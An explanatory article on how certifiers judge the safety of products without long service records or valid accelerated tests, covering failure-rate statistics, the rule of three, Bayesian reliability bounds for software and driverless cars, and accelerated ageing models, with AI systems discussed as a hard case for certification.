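# Judging the safety of systems that have no long service record and no valid accelerated test

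## Why some failures cannot be seen before approval

In safety certification, a regulator, or an independent body acting for one, decides whether a product may enter use. It usually decides before anyone has run a single unit for as long as buyers will. Some failures take years to appear, so the certifier has to judge them from indirect evidence. Engineers commonly get this evidence from tests that speed up ageing, or from the service record (the documented exposure and failures in real use) of the same product or a similar one. Some products, recently including artificial intelligence (AI) systems, offer neither. Developers replace AI systems before a long record can build up, and nobody has found a law that converts a short, hard test into years of ordinary use.

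### What certification decides, and who has to prove it

Aviation has some of the clearest rules. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves an aircraft's design by issuing a type certificate. The FAA's *Compliance with applicable requirements* requires the applicant to show that the design meets every requirement and to explain how it showed this. The applicant must also carry out all the inspections and tests needed to determine compliance (FAA, 2013). *Designation of applicable regulations* (FAA, 2014) requires it to meet any special conditions the agency adds. The applicant then submits a report listing its tests and computations, and the FAA finds that the aircraft complies. For most aircraft, the FAA also uses the flight tests to determine whether there is "reasonable assurance" that the aircraft and its equipment are reliable.

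Reasonable assurance is a judgement based on evidence, mostly from a company that wants approval, and it falls well short of a promise that nothing will fail. The applicant bears the burden of proof, so missing evidence counts against approval. If the regulator had to prove danger instead, a young product would pass by default because its slow failures would not have happened yet. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007), a study by a committee of the US National Academies, likewise says that a software system whose dependability is unknown cannot count as dependable. This burden is difficult for the applicant to meet because it must show something about how the product will perform at an age no unit has reached.

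### Three kinds of failure

A failure mode is one way a product can fail, with its own cause and timing. Electropedia, the online vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission, lists as examples a valve that does not open, an engine that does not start and a software timer that runs out too soon. A product has many failure modes, and evidence about one may have no bearing on another.

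Early failures come from bad manufacture, such as a badly soldered joint that makes a kettle fail in its first week. The *Reliability Engineering Handbook, Volume 1* traces them to poor workmanship, poor quality control and insufficient "burning in", the practice of running new units for a while before they leave the factory. These failures cost money and sometimes kill people, but they appear quickly, so a few weeks of testing on enough units will catch many of them.

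A design fault is present from the first day but causes failure only under certain conditions. The National Research Council describes a car whose airbags went off if the driver pressed the brake pedal with the radio on while somebody was operating a rear window. Simulation tools found the fault in the electronic design, and the maker did not have to recall any cars. Standards writers call the result of such a fault a "systematic failure". According to the IADC Lexicon's *Random Failure*, a glossary page from the drilling industry, repairing the unit without changing the design will usually leave the cause in place, and anyone who recreates the conditions can reproduce the failure. A tester who suspects the combination of radio, brake and window can therefore find the fault in an afternoon, but one who doesn't may drive for years without triggering it.

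Wear-out failures come from use, as when a tyre loses its tread. Electropedia's *wear-out failure* (2015) defines them by "cumulative deterioration caused by the stresses imposed in use", and notes that their probability typically rises with operating time, number of operations or applications of stress. An inspector could discover a design fault in a new tyre because the fault is already there, but wear-out damage does not exist until the tyre has been used.

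### The failure rate over a product's life

Engineers describe the timing of failures with the failure rate, which is the rate at which units that have survived to a given age fail in the next instant. If F(t) is the share of units that have failed by age t, and f(t) is the speed at which that share is growing, the failure rate is h(t) = f(t) / (1 − F(t)), where the denominator is the share of units that have survived. *Assessing Product Reliability*, a handbook chapter from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), shows how to estimate the rate for a population in use by dividing the failures in a month by the product of the number of units working at its start and the 720 hours in it. If 1,000 units reach one year of age and 5 of them fail in the following month, the rate at that age is about 7 failures per million unit-hours, but this does not measure the rate at any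 later age.

The failure rate plotted against age is often shaped like a bathtub. It starts high and falls for several weeks or months as the badly made units fail. It then stays roughly level for most of the product's useful life, and rises at the end as materials wear out. NIST says people have found this pattern repeatedly across mechanical and electronic products.

Other data suggest that the bathtub curve is much less universal. *Reliability-Centered Maintenance* (Nowlan and Heap, 1978), a report by two United Airlines engineers for the US Defense Department, sorted aircraft items into six patterns of failure with age. According to Reliamag's *The Six Failure Patterns*, only 4 percent of the items followed the bathtub curve, and about 89 percent had no wear-out zone. STLE's *Failure probability curves*, a column from a society of lubrication engineers, dates the underlying data to 1968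 and treats the bathtub curve as an aggregate of three simpler curves. The finding is old and comes from airline equipment, and a flat curve covers only the ages that the items reached. Still, it is a reason not to assume that a product will wear out at a predictable age or show warning signs before it does.

Even when products do wear out, the age at which they do so can change by years between generations. Backblaze's *Are Hard Drives Getting Better?* compares three analyses of the drives in that storage company's data centres. In the 2013 analysis, the annual failure rate peaked at 13.73% when drives were about three years and three months old. In 2021 the peak was 14.24%, at seven years and nine months, and in 2025 it was 4.25%, at ten years and three months. Part of the change reflects different purchasing (the early fleet consisted of consumer drives, some of which staff had removed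 from their casings) and a policy of retiring some drives that still worked. Still, an engineer who had used the 2013 curve to predict failures in the later drives would have placed the peak years too early. That error is a cautious one, but a similar prediction for another product could place the peak too late.

According to Texas Instruments' *Reliability terminology*, chip makers rarely have enough short-term and long-term failure data to draw a calibrated bathtub curve for a product, so they use modelling to make up for the missing data.

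### Total exposure is different from age

Suppose a company sells one million units of a device, and each runs for 1,000 hours, or about six weeks without a break, with no failures. The fleet has accumulated a billion unit-hours, but this record contains no information about a fault that appears after 60,000 hours, or about seven years, because no unit has run that long. Running ten million units for the same six weeks would not reveal the fault either.

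Adding together the operating hours of different units assumes that the failure rate does not change with age. If the rate is constant, a million units run for 1,000 hours each provide the same evidence as 10,000 units run for 100,000 hours each. If the rate rises with age, only the smaller fleet provides evidence about the later years, because its units have run longer.

NIST's example of a car fuel pump shows how many wear-out failures a short trial can miss. The share of pumps that have failed by t hours of use is F(t) = 1 − exp(−(t/8,000)^1.5), where the exponent of 1.5 means that the failure rate rises with age. A pump in normal use runs for 800 hours a year, so about 3% of pumps fail in the first year and about 30% within five years. Suppose two trials each total 400,000 pump-hours. If 100 pumps run for 4,000 hours each, about 30 fail. If 4,000 pumps run for 100 hours each, only five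 or six fail. A reader who saw only the totals would conclude that the second batch was about five times as reliable, although the pumps are identical. The wear-out in this example is gradual, and if failures clustered more sharply at a late age, a large fleet of young pumps would reveal even fewer of them.

Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), which sells servers and storage, learned from suppliers in November 2019 and February 2020 that the built-in software of certain solid-state drives contained fatal defects. According to HPE, one defect made drives fail at 32,768 hours of operation (about three years and nine months) and the other at 40,000 hours (about four years and seven months). HPE calculated from shipping dates that the drives with the 40,000-hour defect could not fail from it before October 2020, with the possible exception of one product. Page's *HPE warns of 'critical' bug that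 destroys SSDs after 40,000 hours* reported HPE's statement that no affected drive had yet failed from this defect. That record was no evidence that the drives were free of the defect, because they were not expected to have run long enough to fail from it.

The drives failed because of a design fault that was in their software from the first day and was triggered by age. A failure can therefore take years to appear without any physical wear. The defect also hit every unit at the same age, and StorageReview's *HPE Announces Critical Firmware Update for Specific SAS SSDs* reports HPE's warning that drives put into service together would probably fail together. A customer who kept spare copies of data on drives of the same age therefore had less protection than the number of copies suggested. HPE later announced an unrelated defect that stopped certain drives at 70,000 hours, just short of eight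 years.

A large fleet is still useful because it operates in a wider variety of conditions, though it can't show how vehicles behave at ages none of them has reached. If a failure is triggered by a rare combination of circumstances that can occur at any age, such as the radio, the brake and the window, a million drivers will encounter it far sooner than a hundred.

### What each source of evidence can supply

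Only calculation can provide evidence about ages nobody has observed. Engineers estimate the reliability of the whole from the reliability of its parts. If a computer needs two processors and each has a 99% chance of surviving five years, the chance that both survive is about 98%. Multiplying the chances is valid only if the parts fail independently, which the HPE drives did not, and the result covers only the failure modes that engineers thought to include in the model.

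Engineers can learn a lot about a physical product from a few controlled tests, because physical behaviour is mostly continuous. If a beam holds ten tonnes and twelve, it will also hold eleven. The National Research Council points out that software lacks this continuity, so a correct answer to one input is little evidence that the software will handle similar inputs correctly. Wear-out can also take longer than a test lasts, so engineers speed it up by raising the heat, load or rate of use. They then need a model to translate the results back to normal conditions.

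A single failure proves that a failure mode exists and may reveal its cause, but it does not show how often the failure occurs. In September 1993, an Airbus A320 landed in heavy wind at Warsaw and aquaplaned for nine seconds before its reverse thrust came on. It overran the runway, and one pilot died. The software met its specification, which allowed reverse thrust only when both main landing gears were compressed. The specification assumed that an aircraft was otherwise still in the air, and this one accident showed that the assumption was false. Later airbag recalls similarly showed that slow chemical ageing can cause failures.

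Service records, unlike the other sources, show how often failures occur in real use. They hold for the operational profile in which they arose, meaning the mix of conditions and inputs that the system met and how often it met each. The National Research Council gives the example of an industrial protection system that may fail once in a thousand demands, on the assumption that the plant will call on it no more than ten times a year, which amounts to one failure in a century. If the plant calls on it 1,000 times a year instead, the same system will fail about once a year. The guidance software of the Ariane 4 rocket was dependable until engineers reused it in the Ariane 5, where the old assumptions about its surroundings no longer held and the flight ended in catastrophe. Even within one profile, a record without failures supports only an upper limit on the failure rate.

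None of these sources is enough alone for a demanding claim, so regulators in several fields ask for a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The National Research Council, which calls it a "dependability case", wants it to state which properties the system will have, to what level, and on what assumptions about the environment. The committee sharply criticizes developers' inferring safety from having followed a prescribed process. Some certification schemes imply that the most burdensome processes bring the failure rate below one in a billion hours, but the committee finds no scientific basis for that. A safety case can be wrong too, but it requires the developer to write down the assumption about the landing gear, where a reviewer may catch it.

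### Why AI is a hard case

*Bitrot* (2022), an essay on the engineer's blog Surfing Complexity, observes that programs do not change with use, which is a problem because the world around them does. The National Research Council concludes that a system that was dependable when it entered service may become undependable later, and that someone must then review the case for its approval.

An AI system's surroundings change quickly. People find new uses for the system and come to rely on it for decisions they once checked. The inputs shift, and developers connect the system to tools that did not exist when it was tested. The worrying slow failures arise from the interaction between the system and these surroundings, so even a thorough inspection of the system alone may miss them. The system also changes. A model version is one fixed state of an AI system, and retraining or updating the system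 produces a new version. As the committee puts it, "A modified system is a new system", and changes in one part can alter the behaviour of parts that nobody touched. Evidence about the old version may still apply, but somebody has to show that it does, and new versions come quickly.

An AI system can also be used heavily without having been in service for long. A popular model version can have more conversations in six weeks than a person could read in many lifetimes, and those conversations will bring out many faults that depend on an unusual request. But they all take place with the users, habits and connected tools of those six weeks, so they may not reveal faults that appear only when these change.

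## How much safety a failure-free record can prove

The longer a system runs without failure, the lower the upper limit that its record can set on the failure rate. The basic calculation assumes that the failure rate is constant, that what happens in one hour does not affect the next, and that the operational profile stays the same.

### The rule of three

If a system fails at a constant rate of λ failures per hour, the chance that it runs for T hours without failing is exp(−λT). A system that fails once in 1,000 hours on average has about a 37% chance of getting through its first 1,000 hours without a failure and about a 5% chance of getting through its first 3,000. After T failure-free hours, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is the rate at which such a record would have had a 5% chance of occurring. Setting exp(−λT) = 0.05 gives λT = ln 20, or about 2.996, so the bound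 is about 3/T, a result known as the rule of three.

The 95% bound of 3/T means that a system with a failure rate above 3/T would have had less than a 5% chance of producing the record. It does not mean that this system has a 95% chance of having a rate below 3/T, because that chance also depends on what the engineer had reason to believe beforehand. The bound is also not an estimate of the rate, which might be zero. Showing the same limit with greater confidence takes more exposure, since the bound at 99% is 4.6/T. A single failure in the record raises the 95% bound to about 4.7/T.

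The rule gives impractically long test times for aviation. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) quotes the best-known target, fewer than one catastrophic failure condition in a billion hours of operation for civil transport aircraft. Supporting that with 95% confidence takes 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years on one unit. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need a thousand years. The target is still reasonable, because even at one failure in a billion hours, that fleet has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft carries many critical systems.

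In 2013 the United States had about 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven. Kalra and Paddock's 2016 study for the RAND Corporation, a research institute, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel without a death to show that they were at least as safe as human drivers. The answer was 275 million miles, which is 3 divided by the human death rate, as Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) report in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*. A hundred cars averaging 25 miles an hour day and night would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance, and any change to their software during that time would raise the question of whether the earlier miles still counted.

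### Why testing cannot reach life-critical targets

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA engineers Butler and Finelli examine ways a developer might try to avoid such long tests. They first explain that software, which does not wear out, still has a failure rate because its inputs are random. If a program handles K inputs an hour and gives a wrong answer to a small share p of them, its chance of failing within t hours is 1 − (1 − p)^(Kt). That is almost exactly 1 − exp(−Kpt), the formula for a constant failure rate of Kp per hour.

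A system that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission needs a mean time to failure of about 10 billion hours. An engineer who runs one copy until it fails should expect to wait 1.1 million years. Running ten copies at once cuts the wait to 114,000 years, and running 10,000 cuts it to 114 years, but such systems are so expensive that developers can rarely afford to test more than ten. These waits are for a single failure, and a statistically sound estimate would need several.

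Running the test faster than real time helps some systems. If a program receives one input a day in service and the tester can feed it ten a second, the expected test time falls to 1.3 years, or to 16 days if the program receives one input a month. The gain comes entirely from removing the idle time between inputs, and flight-control software has none because it handles ten or more inputs a second in service. The tester must also check whether each answer is right, which can take longer than producing the answer.

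Butler and Finelli conclude that regulators must either accept a much less demanding requirement or give up on confirming the original one by experiment, and they find neither option appealing. They argue that no feasible test could show that a program meets the target, even though it may well do so.

### What a clean record predicts

The rule of three gives an upper bound on the failure rate, but an operator may care more about how long the system is likely to keep working. Littlewood and Strigini estimate this with Bayesian inference, which starts from a prior (a distribution of belief over the possible failure rates) and reweights each rate by how probable the record would be at that rate.

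For an observer with almost no prior knowledge, they give every possible value of λ the same weight. Multiplying this flat prior by exp(−λt₀), the chance of t₀ failure-free hours, and rescaling so that the probabilities sum to one gives the posterior density t₀·exp(−λt₀). At any given rate, the chance of surviving a further t hours is exp(−λt). Averaging that over the posterior gives

∫₀^∞ exp(−λt) · t₀ · exp(−λt₀) dλ = t₀ / (t₀ + t).

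When t equals t₀, the result is one half. A thousand failure-free hours therefore give an even chance of another thousand, a 91% chance of another hundred, and a 9% chance of another ten thousand. To have an even chance of running a billion hours without failure, a system must already have run a billion hours without failure. The posterior agrees with the rule of three, since 95% of its probability lies below 3/t₀.

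Littlewood and Strigini concede that a prior treating all failure rates as equally plausible is rather unrealistic. They also ask what someone would have to believe beforehand to conclude, after a test of only 1,000 hours, that a system has an even chance of lasting a million. One prior that supports this conclusion gives the system a 46% chance of lasting a million hours before the test begins, and others in the same family give it nearly 50%. The test therefore adds almost nothing, and the conclusion depends on whatever justified the prior.

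### Growth models, redundancy and good practice

Developers usually have evidence beyond a failure-free run, such as a history of faults found and fixed. A reliability-growth model fits a curve to the lengthening intervals between failures and projects the improvement forward. Littlewood and Strigini give an example from a command-and-control system. At the 40th failure, after 6,380 units of running time, the estimated mean time to the next failure was 289 units. By the 130th failure, the estimate had risen less than fourfold, to 1,054 units, while total running time had grown nearly twelvefold, to 74,364 units.

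Testing and repair bring diminishing returns because the faults that cause frequent failures show up first, and the remaining faults rarely cause failures. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. Butler and Finelli extended the reliability growth curves of six experimental programs to the level required for a flight-control system, and found that the last fault alone would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years to appear. This estimate assumes that the curve holds far beyond the data and that every repair works. A bad repair can leave a program worse than before, and the only direct way to rule that out is another long run without failure.

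Redundancy looks more promising because it works well for hardware. Suppose three teams write separate versions of a program, each version fails once in a million runs, and the system takes a majority vote. If the versions fail independently and run once a second, the chance of a wrong majority within an hour is about one in 100 million. Without independence, that chance could be anywhere from zero to about one in a hundred.

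Independence is a poor assumption for programs. Some inputs are hard for everyone, so a failure by one version makes a failure by another more likely, even if the teams never spoke. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of one program each processed a million inputs, and they failed together far more often than independence would predict. Testing can expose dependence that strong, but it can't rule out weaker dependence that still matters. Butler and Finelli imagine versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in 10 million. Someone could test them for a century, probably see no joint failure, assume independence, and conclude that the system was hundreds of times more reliable than it was.

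Good engineering practice is the hardest of these to quantify. Littlewood and Strigini treat each earlier project that used a development method as a trial, and count it as a success if the product met its target. After n successes in n trials, an observer who knew nothing about the method beforehand should expect the next project to succeed with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). Eight successes in eight projects give 90%, and 99% requires 98 successes in 98 projects. The formula is optimistic because it assumes that the new product resembles the old ones and that somebody knows whether those met their targets. Mathematical proof of correctness is stronger evidence than a good process, but proofs can contain errors, and they apply to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, which may not match reality.

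A product that comes from a successful process and has also run for a long time without failing deserves more trust than one with only one of these advantages, but the combined evidence still falls orders of magnitude short of what is needed. Littlewood and Strigini therefore prefer designs that rely less on the software. They cite British nuclear guidance that forbids assuming safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, so separate protection has to provide any further reliability the system needs.

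### What twenty years changed

In their retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) stood by their main conclusion but revised parts of the argument. Cheap computing had made it possible to simulate very long periods of operation, so running time was no longer always the obstacle. Doubt had shifted to the test itself, particularly to the reliability of the test oracle, the means of recognising a wrong answer. If the oracle detects only a share d of the failures, the 95% bound from the rule of three rises from 3/T to 3/(dT). A record checked by an oracle that misses nine failures in ten therefore gives the same bound as a record a tenth as long checked by a perfect oracle.

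They also said that they would now put more weight on the probability that a program is perfect. Reviews and proofs aim to remove every fault, and if they succeeded, the program would never fail, however long it ran. Such evidence helps in estimating the chance that the program has no relevant faults, but it helps little in estimating whether a faulty program fails once in a thousand hours or once in a million. Some standards translate good practice directly into a failure rate, which confuses these two quantities.

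The authors denied having set a fixed limit on the reliability anyone could demonstrate, though others had credited them with one, often one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. They said the limit depends on the system and on the evidence people can collect about it. Meanwhile, the targets had become harder to meet. Britain's Sizewell B nuclear plant had needed a protection system that failed no more than once in 10 million demands, and the design proposed for a later reactor required no more than one failure in a billion. The authors were disappointed that the industry had collected so little data on how often its recommended methods worked, including how often a "proved" property turns out to be false. They wrote that where there isn't enough evidence, society can knowingly accept a less stringent requirement at first, which is the reasoning behind staged release.

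### Conservative Bayesian inference

If the conclusion depends so heavily on the prior, the assessor needs to justify the prior. This is difficult in ordinary Bayesian inference, which requires a probability distribution over every possible failure rate. An assessor may have good grounds for only one or two statements about that distribution and choose the rest of it for convenience. That choice soon matters little when the record contains many failures, but it can determine the conclusion when the record contains none.

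Conservative Bayesian inference, which Bishop and colleagues introduced in 2011, lets an assessor state only the prior beliefs they can defend and leave the rest of the prior unspecified. Zhao and colleagues apply it to driverless cars. Their assessor wants 95% confidence that a car causes fatal accidents no more often than a human driver, which means a rate p of at most 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ per mile. The developer was aiming for a rate ε of 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰ per mile, a hundred times lower. Before any road test, the assessor is prepared to defend one main statement, that there is a 90% chance the car meets the developer's goal. The assessor has no view on how bad the car might be if it misses that goal.

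Infinitely many priors are consistent with that statement. The method finds the one that leaves the least confidence in the claim after accounting for the record. For a record without deaths, this worst prior puts the whole 90% exactly at ε and the remaining 10% just above p. Because a clean record is less likely at higher rates, it supports ε less than any other rate that meets the goal, and it counts less against a rate just above p than against any higher rate.

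Only two possible rates are now left, and Bayes' rule gives the confidence in the claim after n miles without a death:

0.9(1 − ε)ⁿ / [0.9(1 − ε)ⁿ + 0.1(1 − p)ⁿ].

Setting this to 0.95 gives 69 million miles, a quarter of the RAND figure. If the assessor starts with only 10% confidence in the goal, the result is 476 million miles.

The spread in test lengths comes from the assessors' different starting odds. Confidence of 95% means odds of 19 to 1. An assessor who starts at 90% already has odds of 9 to 1, so the road test only has to roughly double them. One who starts at 10% has odds of 1 to 9, so the test has to multiply them by 171. The shorter test is legitimate, but it is short because the assessor had most of the confidence before the test began.

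If the record includes 43 deaths, the RAND calculation requires about 5 billion miles to support a claim that the car is 20% safer than human drivers. The conservative method requires 79 billion, even if the assessor started with 90% confidence. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, note that a death could also force a redesign that makes the earlier data obsolete.

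### How far prior evidence can go

Prior evidence of sound design can therefore reduce the exposure needed by a factor of four in this example. Zhao and colleagues suggest that, for driverless cars, this evidence might come from the record of similar safety systems. A driverless car relies on machine learning, which engineers cannot yet prove correct, but it can also have a much simpler safety system that stops the car when something goes wrong. Engineers can verify that system by established methods, then ask what fraction of similar systems, verified in the same way, later turned out to be free of dangerous faults.

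It is hard to justify 90% prior confidence that a car is a hundred times safer than a human driver. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, that would require eight earlier systems, all of which had met the same goal. Confirming that even one of them had met it from its road record alone would take about 27 billion miles without a death. A developer might argue from the engineering instead and so need fewer road miles, but would then need evidence about the design that justifies 90% confidence rather than 50%.

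The prior also limits what the test can prove. In this example, no number of failure-free miles can support a claim that the car is safer than ε, because the assessor gave no prior reason to believe that it is. The method can still support weaker claims, and it suits modest targets particularly well. Suppose a vehicle on a restricted industrial site is allowed to fail once in 1,000 miles. An assessor who is 90% confident that it meets a goal of one failure in 10,000 miles needs fewer than 1,000 failure-free miles to show that it meets the requirement.

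A prior that is conservative for one claim may not be conservative for another. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) considers an assessor who wants about a 99% chance that a program will handle its next 46 demands. With a uniform prior, the assessor needs to see 4,602 demands without failure. If the assessor keeps only three ranges of that prior and assumes the worst within each, the requirement rises to between 39,000 and 47,000, depending on where the ranges begin and end. The roughly tenfold difference comes from detail in the uniform prior that the assessor might not be able to defend.

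### When the assumptions fail

All these calculations give badly wrong answers if the failure rate changes with age. For example, 100,000 of the HPE drives that stopped working at 32,768 hours could each have run for 30,000 hours without failing. Together they would have run for 3 billion hours, so the rule of three would put their failure rate below one in a billion hours, but every one of them would fail within four months. Butler and Finelli point out that if the rate varies, engineers must measure it separately at each age of interest, which takes more testing than measuring a constant rate would.

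Zhao and colleagues defend a constant failure rate for driverless cars only as a first approximation. The learned software may change during road testing, but if a simple and stable safety system catches most of its errors, the overall failure rate may stay roughly level. That assumption needs checking, because changing the learned software also changes which errors the safety system has to catch.

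They treat a change of surroundings more formally. Suppose the car has covered 69 million miles in one city without a death, enough for the strong prior above, and the company wants to operate in another. If the assessor is certain that the second city is no more dangerous for the car, the company needs no new miles. At 99% certainty, the worst case requires another 19 million miles there without a death. At 80%, it requires 170 million, more than a fresh start would take with the original prior. This can happen because the assessor has no direct belief about the car's safety in the second city, only a belief about how it compares with the first. The same calculation applies to a new version of the software.

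The most fragile assumption is that test outcomes are independent. A sudden change in driving conditions can cause a string of errors, and a program whose internal state has become corrupted may keep failing until someone restarts it. Successes can cluster too, for example when a test generator happens to produce only easy cases. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) extends conservative Bayesian inference to correlated outcomes by letting the outcome of each test depend on the one before.

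In one example, a system has passed 100,000 tests without failing. If the assessor is sure that the tests are independent, the 99% bound on the system's failure probability is about one in 21,000. If the assessor gives just 0.35% prior probability to positive correlation between tests, the bound rises to one in ten, because the worst-case prior allows perfect correlation, in which every test repeats the outcome of the first. A system that fails one time in ten would then have a 90% chance of passing every test, however many were run, so 100,000 passes would be no stronger evidence than one.

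More testing does not solve the problem of correlated test results. If the tests are independent, a longer failure-free record becomes unlikely for a system with even a small failure rate. If the results are perfectly correlated, the record stays just as likely however long it grows. The assessor's confidence in the system therefore eventually falls, unless there is some reason to think the system may have no faults. These are worst cases, and the assessor can counter them with evidence about how the tests were run, such as proof that the system was reset each time and that the inputs were drawn at random from the operational profile. A protection system that acts on rare, separate demands can meet those conditions more easily than a car in traffic. A few early failures can also be evidence against perfect correlation, because perfectly correlated tests would have all failed or all passed.

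## Accelerated ageing tests: how they work and where they mislead

Engineers use accelerated ageing tests when there isn't time to collect enough ordinary operating hours. Escobar and Meeker (2006), in *A Review of Accelerated Test Models*, give the example of a communications satellite whose builders may have only eight months to test parts that must work for 10 or 15 years. The acceleration factor is the number of hours of normal use that one test hour represents, and the estimate of the product's life depends directly on it.

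### Estimating life and provoking weaknesses

Engineers use the term "accelerated test" for two procedures with different purposes. One is the life test, which estimates how long a product will last in normal use. Engineers run it when they already know which failure mode worries them and know something about how the chosen stress speeds it up.

Engineers run a highly accelerated life test (HALT) only to find out what breaks. They expose a few units to harsh combinations of stresses, such as vibration and rapid temperature swings, and study the cause of each failure. They change the design if the same failure could happen in real use. Fixing a failure that couldn't happen in real use wastes money, and Escobar and Meeker cite a costly effort to remove one that only the extreme stress could have produced.

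Despite its name, HALT doesn't measure life. The units that failed had the old design, and nobody knows how many years of use the test represents. Meeker, Sarakakis and Gerokostopoulos list predicting life from HALT among the pitfalls of accelerated testing. *A Statistical Perspective on Highly Accelerated Testing* (2015), a report from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, describes an extreme case in which engineers put a handful of units, often from a pre-production batch, through one very high stress and claim a certain reliability if few or none fail. That claim assumes they know how the chance of failure changes with stress, which they can't learn from testing at a single stress level with no failures.

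### From test data to an estimate of life

A life test needs several stress levels. In one test that Escobar and Meeker describe, engineers wanted to know whether an electronic device would meet its failure-rate target through 10,000 and 30,000 hours at 10°C. None of the 30 units they ran at 10°C failed, so the only failures they could analyse came from the hotter groups: 10 of 100 units at 40°C, 9 of 20 at 60°C and 14 of 15 at 80°C.

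The next step is to fit a life distribution, which gives the share of units that will have failed by each age. For this device the analysts used the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithms of the lifetimes form a bell curve. They assumed that heat moves the bell curve towards shorter lives without changing its width. If so, the share of units that fail within t hours of the test equals the share that would fail within AF × t hours of normal use, where AF is the acceleration factor. The analysts then used a physical law that relates the curve's position to temperature to estimate its position at 10°C.

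The groups differed in size in a useful way, whether by design or by luck. A group tested near normal conditions has to be large to produce even a few failures, and those failures are valuable because they need the least extrapolation. Meeker and colleagues consider it a mistake to test the same number of units at every stress level.

Engineers can sometimes estimate lifetimes without observing any failures, by measuring gradual decline. In a study of light-emitting diodes, analysts defined failure as a fall to 60% of the initial light output. No unit had fallen that far by the end of the test, so they extended each unit's downward trend to that level and used the projected date as its time of failure. This adds another extrapolation, which is valid only if the trend continues as before.

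### The Arrhenius law

The most common law for heat carries the name of Svante Arrhenius, who found it by experiment in the late 1800s. It makes the rate of a simple chemical reaction proportional to exp(−Ea/kT). Dividing the rate at the test temperature by the rate in normal use gives the acceleration factor:

AF = exp[(Ea/k)(1/T_use − 1/T_test)].

T_use and T_test are the temperatures in normal use and in the test, in kelvin (degrees Celsius plus 273.15). Ea is the activation energy, the minimum energy the reaction needs, in electronvolts (eV). Boltzmann's constant, k, is 8.617 × 10⁻⁵ eV per kelvin. A reaction with a higher activation energy speeds up more when the temperature rises.

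Suppose a part works at 55°C (328.15 K) and engineers test it at 125°C (398.15 K) for 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. For these temperatures, (1/k)(1/T_use − 1/T_test) is about 6.22. If the activation energy is 0.7 eV, the acceleration factor is exp(0.7 × 6.22), or about 78, so the test represents 78,000 hours of use, or nearly nine years. If the activation energy is 0.4 eV, the factor is about 12 and the same test represents only 1.4 years.

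The difference also affects any statistical claim based on the test. If 100 parts complete the test without failing and the failure rate is constant, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of about 0.4 failures per million hours of use at an activation energy of 0.7 eV, and about 2.5 at 0.4 eV. The 95% confidence level accounts only for chance in which parts the engineers tested, not for the possibility that they chose the wrong activation energy.

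Estimating the activation energy from a test requires failures, or measurable decline, at two or more temperatures. Engineers who lack these data borrow a value from experience with similar products. For an adhesive-bonded power component tested at 120°C and used at 50°C, experience suggested 0.4 to 0.6 eV. Escobar and Meeker calculate that this range gives an acceleration factor between 13 and 46.

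Most ageing is also more complicated than a single reaction and may involve several chemical steps, each with its own activation energy. The Arrhenius law still works well if one slow step controls the overall rate, but Escobar and Meeker say that engineers usually can't verify this completely. A later law, the Eyring relationship, multiplies the acceleration factor by a power of T_test/T_use. With a power of one, this would raise the factor of 78 by about a fifth, a much smaller effect than that of choosing between 0.4 and 0.7 eV.

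### Humidity, temperature swings and rate of use

Humidity speeds up corrosion and some other chemical damage. Peck's relationship, a common model, multiplies the Arrhenius factor by (RH_test/RH_use)ⁿ, where RH is relative humidity and n depends on the material and the failure mode. If n is 3, raising the humidity from 50% to 85% makes ageing about five times as fast, on top of the effect of heat. For a product that fails by drying out, the engineer has to lower the humidity instead, because a damp test would make it last longer.

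Some products fail because they expand and contract as they heat and cool. Under the Coffin–Manson relationship, the number of cycles to failure is inversely proportional to a power of the temperature range. Escobar and Meeker report a power of about 2 for some metals and about 5 for the plastic that encloses computer chips. Doubling the temperature range therefore cuts the number of cycles to failure to about a quarter for those metals and about one thirty-second for the plastic. A test of a chip that contains both would age the two materials by very different amounts.

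Using a product more often is the simplest way to speed up ageing. A bearing in a washing machine has a median life of 12 years at eight loads a week. At 112 loads a week, it would reach that number of loads in about ten months, and the engineer needs no law of chemistry to convert the result. The method assumes that each load causes the same wear, however quickly the loads follow one another. A toaster that never cools between slices violates this assumption. Some photocopier components last for more copies when the machine prints faster, so a fast test would overstate their life.

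Products can also deteriorate while idle. A car that covers ten years' mileage in a few months on a test track doesn't spend ten winters outdoors, so the test can miss damage that occurs while a car is parked. Meeker and colleagues list ignoring idle time as a pitfall.

### What has to be true for the conversion to work

An engineer can convert test hours into years of use only if the same failure mechanism, the physical or chemical process that produces the failure, operates in the test and in use. In a test of insulation for electromagnets, units failed sooner as the voltage rose, in a fairly regular pattern across the lowest four of five levels. At the highest level, a new failure mode appeared, probably because heat had built up in the material, and the analysts left out those results. Something similar happened in the study of light-emitting diodes at the hottest and most heavily loaded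 setting. Engineers who at first included the results from that setting got physically impossible estimates of life in normal use.

The chosen stress doesn't speed up every ageing mechanism. In a lithium-ion battery, heat speeds up the growth of a film on the electrode, but deposits of metallic lithium form mainly in the cold. A test that keeps the battery in a hot chamber for months would therefore miss an important kind of winter damage.

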